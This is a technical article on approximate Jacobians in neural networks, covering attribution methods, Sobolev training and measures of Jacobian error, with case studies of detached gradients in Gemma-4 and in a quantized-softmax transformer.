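A shift common to all the logits cancels because a probability, like an attention weight, changes only when its score changes by more or less than the weighted average change across all scores. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that two training runs could produce models with the same probabilities and probability gradients but very different logit gradients. A map of important pixels based on the logits could then differ greatly between two models that output the same probabilities.

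Probabilities have their own drawback, because their derivatives shrink when the model is confident. In the two-class example, the slope of the first probability is 0.25 at x = 0 but only 0.0066 at x = 5. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, because it is x in both models and so its slope is always 1.

A common shift in the logits is harder to produce in a language model, where the logits are usually a fixed matrix times the output embedding. It requires a direction in the embedding space that raises every token's logit by the same amount, and depending on the matrix, there may be none. If there is one, changes along it affect the Jacobian of the output embedding but not the model's predictions.

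Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they often highlight recognizable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this happens because the gradients reflect what the network has implicitly learned about the distribution of images. If one treats the exponential of a class's logit as an unnormalized probability density over images in that class, the logit's gradient points toward images more typical of the class.

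To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. One version had an extra training objective, called score matching, that improves the implicit density. Another had an objective that makes it worse. They used the gradient to rank pixels by importance, replaced the least important ones, and measured how much accuracy each network kept. The score-matched network kept more than the standard one, and the network with the worse density kept the least.

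A second experiment used gradients from all the versions to choose which pixels to remove from the standard network's inputs. Gradients from the score-matched network identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. A matrix can therefore do well on a removal test without being the derivative of the tested model. Other researchers have trained networks to give misleading gradient-based explanations while keeping their accuracy.

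Srinivas and Fleuret advise avoiding logit gradients for interpretability where possible. Their objection concerns what these gradients reveal about a classifier's decisions. The logit gradient still correctly describes how a particular trained network's logits respond to small changes.

### Training on derivatives

When the derivatives of a target function are available, a network can learn them along with the outputs. Czarnecki and colleagues introduced this method in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017). The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions takes their derivatives into account. For a network f and a target t, a simple version of the loss at an input x is

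‖f(x) − t(x)‖² + ‖J_f(x) − J_t(x)‖²,

where the second term is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. Computing both Jacobians in full would be expensive, so the method can compare them along a random vector v. If the coordinates of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖(J_f − J_t)v‖² equals the full second term.

Czarnecki and colleagues found that the method improved accuracy on new data, particularly with little training data. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) mentions network compression as an application, since the original network can provide derivatives for training the smaller one. *Towards Sobolev Pruning* (2023) uses a Sobolev loss to train surrogates, networks that stand in for another model.

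Hornik and colleagues proved in 1990 that networks with suitable smooth activation functions can approximate a function and its derivatives at the same time. According to Cocola and Hand, Czarnecki and colleagues extended this kind of result to ReLU networks.

A network of fixed size may still have no weights that minimize the error. Two sigmoid units can compute (σ(x + h) − σ(x))/h, which approaches the slope of the sigmoid as h shrinks. But the output weights are 1/h and −1/h, so they grow without limit. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* considers limits of this kind and concludes that Sobolev training does not prevent the weights from growing, although in its experiments they grew slowly while the error fell quickly.

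Matching derivatives at the training inputs does not determine the derivatives elsewhere. The function 100 · sin²(πx) has zero value and zero slope at every whole number, so adding it to a network would not change a Sobolev loss measured at those points. At x = 0.25, however, its slope is about 314. Guaranteeing the derivative between training inputs again requires a limit on how quickly it can change.

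### From equal derivatives to equal outputs

Equal derivatives do not imply equal outputs either, because adding a constant to a function changes its outputs but not its derivatives. If two functions have the same Jacobian throughout a connected region, they can differ there only by a constant. Multiplying a correct Jacobian by the input also need not reproduce the output. For example, the true Jacobian of RMSNorm, multiplied by the input at which it is evaluated, gives zero.

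Approximate agreement carries over better from Jacobians to outputs than from outputs to Jacobians. Suppose two functions have the same output at one input, and the largest singular value of the difference between their Jacobians is at most η along a path of length L from that input. Then their outputs at the end of the path differ by at most ηL, with no condition on the second derivative. For example, if η = 0.01 and L = 3, the outputs differ by at most 0.03. The Jacobians have to be close along the whole path. If they match only at the starting point, the outputs can diverge as the input moves away from it.

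## How to measure the error of an approximate Jacobian

A researcher can test an approximate Jacobian against the network's output, the true Jacobian, or the network's response to changes in its input. Most of these tests don't require building either matrix.

### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error compares f(x) with Mx, where M is the approximate matrix. Golden measured it first as a ratio of standard deviations and later as a ratio of norms (lengths). He also used PyTorch's `allclose` function, which passes only if every coordinate satisfies

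|reconstruction − output| ≤ a + r · |output|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. The software package glass_box_umap instead divides the largest error in any coordinate by the largest output.

These versions can give different results. Suppose the output is (4, −4, 0.1) and the reconstruction is (4.1, −3.9, 0.2), so every coordinate is 0.1 too high. The ratio of norms is 3.1%, and the largest error is 2.5% of the largest output. The ratio of standard deviations is zero because the error does not vary across coordinates. With both tolerances at 0.05, `allclose` fails because of the last coordinate, which is off by 100%. The ratio of norms is a good overall summary, but a few large coordinates can dominate it.

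Rounding limits how small all of these measured errors can be, and the limit can be well above the rounding step if large terms cancel. If two tokens contribute 1,000 and −999 to an output of 1, a relative error of 10⁻⁷ in each contribution can become an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the sum. In bfloat16, where the rounding step is 0.8%, an error of 1% may come entirely from rounding, or it may include the effect of a small component that the method handled wrongly. Repeating the test in 64-bit arithmetic distinguishes the two cases.

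The test needs only the product Mx, which one forward-mode pass in the direction v = x can compute with about three times the compute of running the network, whereas building the matrix for Llama 3.2 3B takes 3,072 backward passes. But a low reconstruction error shows only that the code detaches a consistent set of factors. The rank-one matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² passes every version of the test, while the true Jacobian of a transformer fails.

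### Comparing the two Jacobians

Write E = J − J⁺ for the omitted term. The relative Frobenius error is

‖E‖_F / ‖J‖_F.

For a matrix with n columns, ‖E‖_F² is also n times the average of ‖Eu‖² over random directions u of length 1, so it measures the error for a typical random change in the input.

The spectral norm ‖E‖₂ is the largest singular value of E, which is the error for the worst direction. It is never larger than the Frobenius norm, but the relative spectral error ‖E‖₂/‖J‖₂ can be much larger than the relative Frobenius error. For RMSNorm at the width of Llama 3.2 3B, the relative Frobenius error is 1.8% and the relative spectral error is 100%.

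Cosine similarity treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and computes

c = ⟨J, J⁺⟩ / (‖J‖_F ‖J⁺‖_F),

where ⟨J, J⁺⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It ignores scale, so the half rule for a plain product gets a perfect 1. High values also sound better than they are. Even after rescaling J⁺ as favorably as possible, the relative Frobenius error is √(1 − c²), which is 14% for a cosine of 0.99 and 31% for 0.95.

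Studies that interpret singular vectors need to know whether J and J⁺ have the same leading ones. Put the top k right singular vectors of each matrix into the columns of V and V⁺. Their overlap,

‖VᵀV⁺‖_F² / k,

is 1 if they span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. For random subspaces of an n-dimensional space it averages k/n, or about 0.005 for k = 16 and n = 3,072. The overlap says nothing about the singular values, and it is unstable when they are nearly equal. The diagonal matrices with entries (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) differ by only 1%, but their top singular vectors are perpendicular. With k = 2 the overlap is 1. A study should therefore report several values of k, along with the singular values themselves.

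The remaining option is to measure the error along a chosen direction δ, as ‖Eδ‖ / ‖Jδ‖. This takes one forward-mode product with each matrix. Useful directions include the difference between two token embeddings, a steering vector, and the input itself. In a study of one output score, the corresponding measure is ‖Eᵀu‖ / ‖Jᵀu‖, where u is the direction of that score. It takes two backward passes and covers all the tokens at once.

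The function f(a, b) = (ab, a + 3b) shows how much these measures can differ. At (2, 5), the Jacobian J has rows (5, 2) and (1, 3). Detaching a inside the product gives the approximation J⁺, which has rows (0, 2) and (1, 3).

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of J⁺ | 0 |
| Relative Frobenius error | 0.80 |
| Relative spectral error | 0.86 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top right singular vectors | 0.50 |
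| Relative error when only a changes | 0.98 |
| Relative error when only b changes | 0 |

An overlap of 0.50 is no better than chance here, because two random directions in a plane also average 0.50.

### Estimating the error with random vectors

If the coordinates of v are independent standard normal numbers, the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix, so the average of ‖Ev‖² is ‖E‖_F². Averaging ‖Jv − J⁺v‖² over K random draws of v therefore estimates the squared Frobenius error. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2023) gives this as the basic estimator for a matrix available only through products with vectors. Both products must use the same v. Comparing separate estimates of ‖J‖_F and ‖J⁺‖_F would not work, since two very different matrices can have equal norms. The same products can also be used to estimate the cosine, because the average of (Jv)ᵀ(J⁺v) is ⟨J, J⁺⟩.

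Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, used random vectors v in the output space to train image classifiers that are less sensitive to small changes. For vectors of length 1 and a network with C outputs,

‖J‖_F² = C · average of ‖Jᵀv‖².

One equation in the paper leaves out the factor C, but its algorithm includes it. In the paper's experiments, a single random vector per image trained the network about as well as the exact norm, using about 1.3 times the compute of ordinary training. The estimate's error is proportional to 1/√K.

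How many vectors a measurement needs depends on the stable rank R of E. With normal random vectors, the relative standard deviation of the estimate of ‖E‖_F² is at most

√(2 / (KR)).

With 100 vectors, this is 14% if R = 1 and 2% if R = 50. A low-rank error is harder to estimate because most random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the few directions that contribute to it. Even so, 100 vectors take 200 products, whereas building J and J⁺ for Llama 3.2 3B takes 6,144 backward passes.

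One of those directions can be handled exactly. The error along the input, Ex = Jx − f(x), takes a single product with J. Random vectors perpendicular to x then estimate the rest:

‖E‖_F² = ‖Ex‖² / ‖x‖² + (squared error perpendicular to x).

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses perpendicular vectors in this way to estimate the corresponding part of J. Applying the split to the error matrix also shows whether J⁺ is wrong mainly for changes that rescale the input, as with RMSNorm, or for changes in other directions too.

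Random vectors v in the output space suit language models because one backward pass returns a gradient for every token. The squared length of each token's part of Eᵀv, averaged over v, estimates the squared Frobenius error of that token's block of the Jacobian. A random change to all the embeddings at once would mix the errors from different tokens.

The spectral norm takes more work to compute. The power method estimates it by starting with a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by E and then Eᵀ, which turns it toward the direction in which the error is largest. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) explain in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that the starting vector should be random because any fixed vector is perpendicular to the dominant direction of some matrices, and the method would miss that direction. A few steps usually give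 a satisfactory estimate, but stopping early makes it a lower bound on the worst error.

It is also possible to estimate the Frobenius error without computing the true derivative at all. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) estimates ‖J‖_F² by adding small random noise to the input and averaging the squared change in the output. Subtracting the change that J⁺ predicts gives the error instead:

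‖J − J⁺‖_F² ≈ (1/σ²) · average of ‖f(x + ε) − f(x) − J⁺ε‖²,

where each coordinate of the noise ε has standard deviation σ. The noise has to be small enough for the network to respond almost linearly, but large enough for the change in output to exceed the rounding error.

### Finite differences

The usual check on derivative code has the same trade-off. A central difference estimates the response to a step along u as

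Ju ≈ (f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)) / 2h.

According to PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), the library's `gradcheck` function builds the full Jacobian twice, once by backpropagation and once by changing each input coordinate in turn, and compares the entries. A faster mode draws a random vector v and a random direction u, and compares only the number vᵀJu. An error in the Jacobian will rarely leave this number unchanged, but finding which entries are wrong requires the full comparison.

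Central differences use only the forward pass, which detaching does not change, so they approximate J whatever the backward pass does. Running `gradcheck` on a network with detached factors should therefore fail, and the mismatch it reports is the omitted term.

If h is too large, the function's nonlinearity distorts the estimate by an amount proportional to h². If h is too small, the two outputs are almost equal and rounding error, which grows as 1/h, dominates. The best h is roughly the cube root of the relative rounding step. The table assumes a function whose input, output and third derivative are around 1.

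| Arithmetic | Best step h | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 32-bit | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| bfloat16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

A copy of the code in the Android source repository has a default step of 10⁻⁶, with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and a relative tolerance of 10⁻³. That step is reasonable in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it could produce a rounding error of about 0.06, which would hide most of the errors the test is meant to detect. A deep network also accumulates rounding errors from layer to layer, so its best step is larger than the table suggests. The step should also scale with the norm of the input, because normalization makes the network respond to relative changes.

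If a network has a known symmetry, some errors can be detected without finite differences. When moving the input along a direction d never changes the output, Jd = 0, so multiplying the approximate Jacobian by d is enough to check whether it agrees. For example, adding the same constant to every softmax score leaves the output unchanged, so the gradients for the scores add up to zero.

Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026) broke this rule with a detach in *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention*. They replaced the exponential in softmax with a coarse table of values, spaced between the smallest and largest score in each row. Detaching those two scores left the forward pass unchanged, but the gradients no longer summed to zero. Training looked normal for 25 to 30 million tokens and then went wrong, with final perplexity between 1.9 and 22 times that of matching runs with the full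 gradient. Forcing the gradients to sum to zero did not fix training. Failing a symmetry check proves that a derivative is wrong, but passing it doesn't rule out errors in other directions.

### The remainder test

The remainder is the part of the network's response that a matrix M fails to predict:

‖f(x + hδ) − f(x) − hMδ‖.

If the function is smooth, halving h eventually divides the remainder by four when M is the true Jacobian, but only by two when M gives the wrong response along δ. dolfin-adjoint's *Verification*, a guide to checking the derivatives of physics simulations, gives an example in which four halvings of h reduce the remainder from 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of about 242, close to the 256 expected from dividing by exactly four each time.

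For SiLU at t = 2, the true slope is 1.091 and the detached slope is 0.881. Their remainders are:

| Step h | With the true slope | With the detached slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.00248 | 0.0865 |
| 0.2 | 0.00080 | 0.0428 |
| 0.1 | 0.00022 | 0.0212 |
| 0.05 | 0.00006 | 0.0106 |

The second column shrinks by factors that approach four, and the third by factors of about two. Dividing the last entry by its step gives 0.211, close to the omitted slope of 0.210, so the test measures the omission as well as detecting it. tlm_adjoint's *Verifying derivative calculations* points out that each run checks only one direction, so it is worth repeating the test with others.

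Potyka and colleagues use the same condition to define local quantitative faithfulness. A set of scores s is faithful in this sense if remainder/h goes to zero as the step size h does. They prove that only the gradient g qualifies. For a step of size h along coordinate i, the remainders for s and g differ by h(gᵢ − sᵢ). If both s and g are faithful, this difference divided by h must go to zero. But gᵢ − sᵢ doesn't depend on h, so gᵢ = sᵢ.

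They also state that the gradient's remainder becomes negligible compared with that of any other set of scores. But in a direction where s and g predict the same change, their remainders are identical, so J⁺ can be as accurate as J in some directions, as it is when only b changes in the example above.

The definition does not say how small a step must be. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose output is the logistic function of x². At x = −0.5 the slope is negative, and raising x to 0 lowers the output from 0.56 to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases the output to 0.73. The closer the starting x is to zero, the smaller the range over which the slope's sign matches the direction of the output's change.

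It is therefore useful to divide the remainder by the actual change in the output and plot the result for many step sizes, up to the distance between two token embeddings. A matrix of zeros would have a relative remainder of 1. If J and J⁺ both have relative remainders near 1 at the distance that matters for a study, their accuracy for tiny steps is of little practical use.

The large steps should point in many directions. In a model without biases, the detached Jacobian perfectly predicts the effect of setting the whole input to zero, but that step is equivalent to the reconstruction test.

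### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, average the squared remainder over whatever changes a researcher cares about. For an explanation φ of a single output, the infidelity is

average over I of (φᵀI − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²,

where I is the amount removed from the input. Lower is better. The measure treats the network as a black box and takes one run for each change, in addition to the original run.

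The explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of changes I. If I is always the whole input, any φ that satisfies φᵀx = f(x) − f(0) has zero infidelity, including the rows of J⁺ and of the rank-one matrix. If the changes are tiny steps along each coordinate, the best explanation approaches the gradient. If each change sets one coordinate to zero, multiplying the best explanation elementwise by the input gives the effect of removing each coordinate separately.

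The product ab at a = 2 and b = 5 illustrates the effect of mixing these changes. If a researcher chooses with equal probability to remove a, b, or both, the output drops by 10 in every case.

| Explanation | Predicted drops (a, b, both) | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient, (5, 2) | 10, 10, 20 | 33.3 |
| a detached, (0, 2) | 0, 10, 10 | 33.3 |
| Half rule, (2.5, 1) | 5, 5, 10 | 16.7 |
| Best possible, (3.33, 1.33) | 6.7, 6.7, 13.3 | 11.1 |

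The true gradient and the detached one have the same infidelity, and the half rule has a lower infidelity than either. Without the case in which both inputs are removed, the true gradient would have zero infidelity. A low infidelity therefore shows that a method predicts the effects of the changes used in the test, and it is evidence about the derivative only if those changes were small. The 2026 paper *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* accordingly makes the distribution of changes part of the criterion. Infidelity is also in squared output units, so comparing models requires dividing it by the average squared change in the output (100 in this example).

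Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the input moves slightly. Max-sensitivity measures stability, not accuracy, so an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score. J⁺ might well be more stable than J, since it leaves out derivatives that can fluctuate rapidly, but that alone would not make it a better description of the network.

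### Residual connections inflate cosine similarity

Two Jacobians between points in the residual stream can look alike just because both contain the identity matrix. Let

J₁ = I + R₁,  J₂ = I + R₂,

where R₁ and R₂ are perpendicular to I and to each other, and each has half the Frobenius norm of I. The sum of matching products is then ‖I‖_F², and each matrix has a squared norm of 1.25 ‖I‖_F², so the cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8. R₁ and R₂, which hold everything the layers contribute, have a cosine of 0.

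A shared identity term can inflate the cosine similarity between two Jacobians. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a 2026 release, provides averaged Jacobians of the kind that J-Lens uses, from 24 points in the open language model's training. It compares them by multiplying each transposed matrix by the same 32 random vectors. The cosine between the products for a randomly initialized model and those for the fully trained one was 0.509. Since Jᵀv = v + (J − I)ᵀv, subtracting v from each product removes the identity's contribution, and the cosine then fell to 0.008. With this correction, the similarity also changed steadily in one direction over training.

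The release also shows that an incorrect Jacobian can have a high cosine with the correct one. An earlier version of the code mistakenly computed the Jacobian for the neighboring layer, and its cosine with a published Jacobian was still 0.96. The corrected code reached 0.998. Sampling noise also lowers the cosine. Two Jacobians from the same model, averaged over separate sets of 25 texts, had a cosine of 0.987, so a difference of that size is not evidence of a real change.

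The identity affects the relative Frobenius error as well. It cancels in J − J⁺ but still enlarges ‖J‖_F in the denominator. Suppose J = I + R, where R is again half the size of I, and an approximation omits R completely. Its relative error is only 45% and its cosine with J is 0.89, although it contains nothing about the layers. Dividing by the size of the layers' contribution,

‖J − J⁺‖_F / ‖J − I‖_F,

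gives the more informative answer of 100%. This correction applies when both ends lie in the residual stream. The final normalization rescales the identity path, so it is simplest to stop just before it.

### What a study should report

In the table, a product means multiplying a vector by J, J⁺ or one of their transposes. K is the number of random vectors or changes.

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss | Cost |
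|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Mistakes in constructing J⁺ | Wrong derivatives | 1 product |
| Relative Frobenius error | Average error over random directions | A large error in a few directions | 2K products |
| Relative spectral error | The worst error in any direction | How common large errors are | About 4 products per step for E, 2 for J |
| Cosine similarity | Differences in pattern | Wrong scale; inflated by the identity | 2K products |
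| Singular subspace overlap | Different leading directions | Wrong singular values | Repeated products with both matrices |
| Error along a chosen direction | Errors in the changes under study | Errors in all other directions | 2 products |
| Symmetry check | Responses that should be zero | All other errors | 1 product |
| Remainder test | Wrong derivatives, and the range where a correct one is useful | Errors in untested directions | 1 product per direction and 1 run per step |
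| Infidelity | Errors for a chosen set of changes | Errors for other changes | K runs |

A study that uses J⁺ to describe how a network responds to its input should report at least the following:

- the detached factors, the two points in the network that the matrix connects, and the arithmetic precision
- the reconstruction error in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, as a check on the code
- the relative Frobenius error with the identity removed from the denominator, including its spread over many inputs and the number of random vectors
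- the error along the directions that the study's conclusions depend on, and an estimate of the spectral error
- the relative remainder of both J and J⁺, from small steps up to changes as large as those in the study
- the same scores for the identity matrix and an untrained network, as a baseline

The errors should be computed for each input before any averaging. If J⁺ is too high on one prompt and too low on another, the two errors can cancel in an averaged matrix.

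## Measured differences in large networks

Two studies, one by Lee and one by Zhu and colleagues, measured how detaching part of a language model changes the gradient of its loss. This gradient combines the rows of a Jacobian along one output direction into a single vector, so its error doesn't determine the error of the whole matrix. In Lee's study, tiny errors in the forward pass changed the "true" gradient almost completely, which is a problem for any comparison with it.

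### What Lee detached in Gemma-4

Lee was training Gemma-4-12B, which has 48 layers, to locate liver lesions in CT scans. The training used LoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and learns small corrections to them. The gradients in the study are derivatives of the loss with respect to these corrections, not the input.

Lee computed each gradient in 16-bit bfloat16 and in 32-bit arithmetic. In the upper half of the model, the two versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with median cosines of at least 0.98. In the lowest third, they were almost perpendicular, with medians of 0.02 and 0.01 for two groups of eight layers.

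To find which layers caused the difference between the 16-bit and 32-bit gradients, Lee backpropagated a fixed gradient from layer 21 to layer 11 in 32-bit arithmetic, but gave some layers the inputs from the 16-bit run. The median cosine similarity with the pure 32-bit result fell to 0.07 when layers 19 to 21 received the 16-bit inputs. It was 0.99 when layers 12 to 14 received them, and 0.93 for layers 15 to 18.

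Lee therefore detached the outputs of the feedforward components in layers 19 to 21, but only at positions that held image data. The median cosine then rose to 0.94, even with 16-bit inputs in every layer. The gradient could still reach the lower layers through the residual stream, through attention and through the same feedforward components at text positions.

This matrix differs from Golden's J⁺, which keeps one factor of every gated product. Lee removed both factors in a few places and changed nothing elsewhere.

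The table compares the two gradients for layers 0 to 11 on five image prompts, in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column is calculated from the cosines and lengths that Lee reports.

| Prompt | Cosine | Length of standard gradient | Length of detached gradient | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 73.7 | 1.48 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 3.38 | 0.91 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 4.43 | 1.30 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 13.7 | 0.84 | 99% |
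| 5 | 0.30 | 11.6 | 0.96 | 98% |

The detached gradient is barely closer to the standard one than a vector of zeros, which would have a relative error of 100%. Nearly all of the gradient in the lowest quarter of the model depended on three feedforward components at image positions.

Those components contributed little to the forward pass. Setting their outputs to zero at image positions raised the loss only from 0.653 to 0.697, whereas doing the same at text positions raised it to 1.33. On the prompt with the largest gradient, a single image patch received 54% of the squared length of the gradient arriving at layer 11. The patch was a dark area near the edge of the scan, not the lesion. A large derivative can therefore come from a component whose removal would barely change the loss. DAVE drops the derivatives of rapidly fluctuating factors for a similar reason.

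### Noise and lower precision

Lee also measured how noise in the forward pass changed each gradient. Lee multiplied every number in each layer's output by 1 + σε, where ε is a standard normal random number. At σ = 10⁻⁶, several times the rounding step of 32-bit arithmetic, the standard gradient had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its noise-free version. The table shows the results for larger σ.

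| Relative noise σ | Cosine of the standard gradient with its noise-free version | Same for the detached gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | −0.38 to 0.97 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| 10⁻³ | −0.74 to 1.00 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| 3 × 10⁻³ | −0.50 to 0.56 | 0.53 to 0.93 |

Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changes each token's internal state by a median of 0.3% to 1.3%, depending on the layer. Much smaller noise already disrupts most of the standard gradients, which is consistent with the median cosine of −0.02 between their 16-bit and 32-bit versions. Detaching raised the median to 0.43, which is still poor, and it made the agreement worse on one of the five prompts.

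The detached gradient is more reproducible, but it reliably reproduces a vector that differs greatly from the derivative.

The two precisions can also disagree on prompts without images. On text prompts padded to about 2,260 tokens, Gemma-4-12B had a median cosine of −0.13 in its lowest 12 layers, compared with about 0.7 on short prompts. Gemma-4-31B behaved similarly. Qwen3.8-27B was much less affected, with cosines of 0.67 to 0.93 on the CT prompts, and Lee doesn't know why. The detaching experiments covered only image prompts in Gemma-4-12B, so they don't establish a typical error for language models.

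### What happened to the loss

A gradient should predict how the loss changes after a small step. Lee moved the LoRA corrections in layers 0 to 11 a short distance against the standard gradient g, then separately against the detached gradient, and measured the loss each time. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the loss should initially fall by ‖g‖ per unit distance in the first case and ‖g‖ cos θ in the second.

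The table gives the drop in loss divided by the distance moved, calculated from Lee's results. A negative number means that the loss rose.

| Prompt | Standard, distance 10⁻⁵ | Detached, 10⁻⁵ | Standard, 10⁻⁴ | Detached, 10⁻⁴ | Standard, 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Detached, 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −1.2 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
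| 4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | −4.9 | 0.9 | −2.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 5.2 | −4.1 |

At the shortest distance, the standard gradient lowered the loss more on every prompt, as expected for the direction of steepest descent. But on prompt 1, the predicted rate of decrease was 74, while the actual rate was 31 at a distance of 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 at 10⁻⁴. On prompt 4, the loss was already rising at 10⁻⁴.

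At 10⁻⁴, the detached direction lowered the loss on all five prompts and the standard direction on four, but the detached direction produced the larger drop on only two. At 10⁻³, the standard direction lowered the loss on four prompts and the detached direction on three. Lee calls these results modest support for the detached direction, and five prompts are hardly enough to support a stronger claim.

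All these distances are much shorter than a normal training step, which changes millions of parameters. After 300 steps of actual training, the average validation loss over four runs was 0.296 with the detach and 0.336 without it, and the detach raised the share of predictions inside the correct box from 75% to 88%. A standard run in 32-bit arithmetic only reached a loss of 0.332, so more precision didn't give the same benefit. The gain disappeared when Lee froze the lower layers. Lee points out that these results show the detached gradient trains better on this task, but don't show that it estimates the true gradient better.

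### Rounding, ill-conditioning and points without a derivative

Rounding is an error in the numbers that a program stores. Ill-conditioning, in Lee's sense, is a property of the function: a tiny change in the internal states changes the derivative a great deal. Take

f(x) = sin(1000x) / 1000.

At x = 1.003 the function's slope is −0.67, but bfloat16 rounds 1.003 to 1, where the slope is 0.56. Even if every later calculation were exact, the program would return a slope with the wrong sign. The outputs at the two points differ by less than 0.002, so a check of the forward pass could easily miss the problem.

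Lee separated the effects of rounding in the forward and backward passes by running the backward pass in 32-bit arithmetic on the states from a 16-bit forward pass. The resulting gradient had a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 with the ordinary 16-bit gradient. Rounding in the backward pass therefore caused almost none of the disagreement, and the 16-bit gradient was close to the correct derivative for slightly wrong internal states.

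32-bit arithmetic makes those states accurate enough, but it doesn't make the function less sensitive. The 32-bit gradient passed the test with noise of 10⁻⁶, so it is a valid reference for the derivative, but it described the loss only over a very short distance.

The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Fernando and Guitchounts found values of around 10⁶ for the Jacobians of the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and between 10² and 10³ for the middle ones. A high condition number means that a layer's Jacobian stretches some directions far more than others, but not that the Jacobian changes quickly with the input. A linear layer, for example, can have a condition number of a million even though its Jacobian is the same for every input.

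Other models may be less sensitive than Gemma-4-12B. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* tested this by moving one token's embedding slightly in a random direction. In every transformer tested, the relative change in the sampled Jacobian blocks was of the same order as the relative size of the step. This is a milder test than Lee's, which disturbed every token in nearly every layer, so the results don't conflict.

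A third problem arises where part of a network has no derivative. ReLU has a kink at zero, where software usually sets its slope to 0. Now consider

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its true slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, neither term is differentiable, and automatic differentiation returns 0 because it uses a slope of 0 for both. Higher precision doesn't correct this when the input is exactly zero, although it makes exact zeros and ties less common.

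Maximum functions have a similar problem when two scores tie for the largest. According to Zhu and colleagues, PyTorch's `amax` then splits the gradient equally between them. Functions that jump are worse, because the derivatives on either side can be correct without reflecting the jump. For example, one version of their approximate softmax gives a weight of zero to any score more than 6 below the largest, but a score just above that cutoff gets a weight of about 0.0025 before normalization.

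Kinks probably don't explain Lee's results, since earlier Gemma models use a smooth activation function and the gradient changed gradually as the noise grew.

### Finite differences in an approximate softmax

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with detached scores is easier to interpret because they knew the exact derivative. The approximate softmax they examined most closely tabulated the exponential at 33 points between each row's smallest and largest scores and interpolated between them. A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters trained as well with this approximation as with ordinary softmax, provided the backward pass included the derivatives through the smallest and largest scores. In 64-bit tests, their formulas for these derivatives agreed with automatic differentiation to within 10⁻⁹.

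They then detached the largest and smallest scores. A finite-difference test confirmed that adding the same constant to every score gives a derivative of zero, but the detached backward pass returned −0.002. Finite differences matched the detached derivatives for changes to the other scores, so a test that sampled only those would have found no error.

To measure the total error, they took two correctly trained models at two points in training and gave both versions of each softmax the same incoming gradient. The relative error of the detached gradient with respect to the scores, averaged over 12 layers, was:

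| Derivatives kept | After 20 million tokens | After 40 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither extreme score | 36% and 38% | 51% and 52% |
| Through the smallest score only | 36% and 38% | 51% and 52% |
| Through the largest score only | 0.8% in both models | 0.9% in both models |

The key with the largest score accounted for about 99.9% or more of the squared error. Restoring the derivative for that key also removed nearly all of the increase in loss caused by detaching. The two runs that kept this derivative ended with losses 0.015 and 0.009 above those of the runs with the full gradient, compared with about 0.8 for the fully detached runs.

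These percentages are errors within individual layers. They don't include the effect of each error on the gradient passed to earlier layers, so they can't be compared directly with the 94% to 100% in Gemma-4. Lee's detach changed the gradient almost completely and improved the training result, while this one left much of each local gradient intact but eventually ruined training.

### Estimating Jacobian norms from attention

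*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* compares attention with the Jacobian of the next-token scores with respect to the token embeddings. For each head, the researchers multiply the attention weight on a token by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token, then average over the later positions and sum over the heads. The result, called marginal attention, estimates how strongly each token influences the model, and computing it takes only a forward pass.

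The estimate starts from frozen attention and simplifies it further. It treats each layer separately, so it leaves out the feedforward components and any influence that travels through several layers. It also adds lengths, so two heads can't cancel each other.

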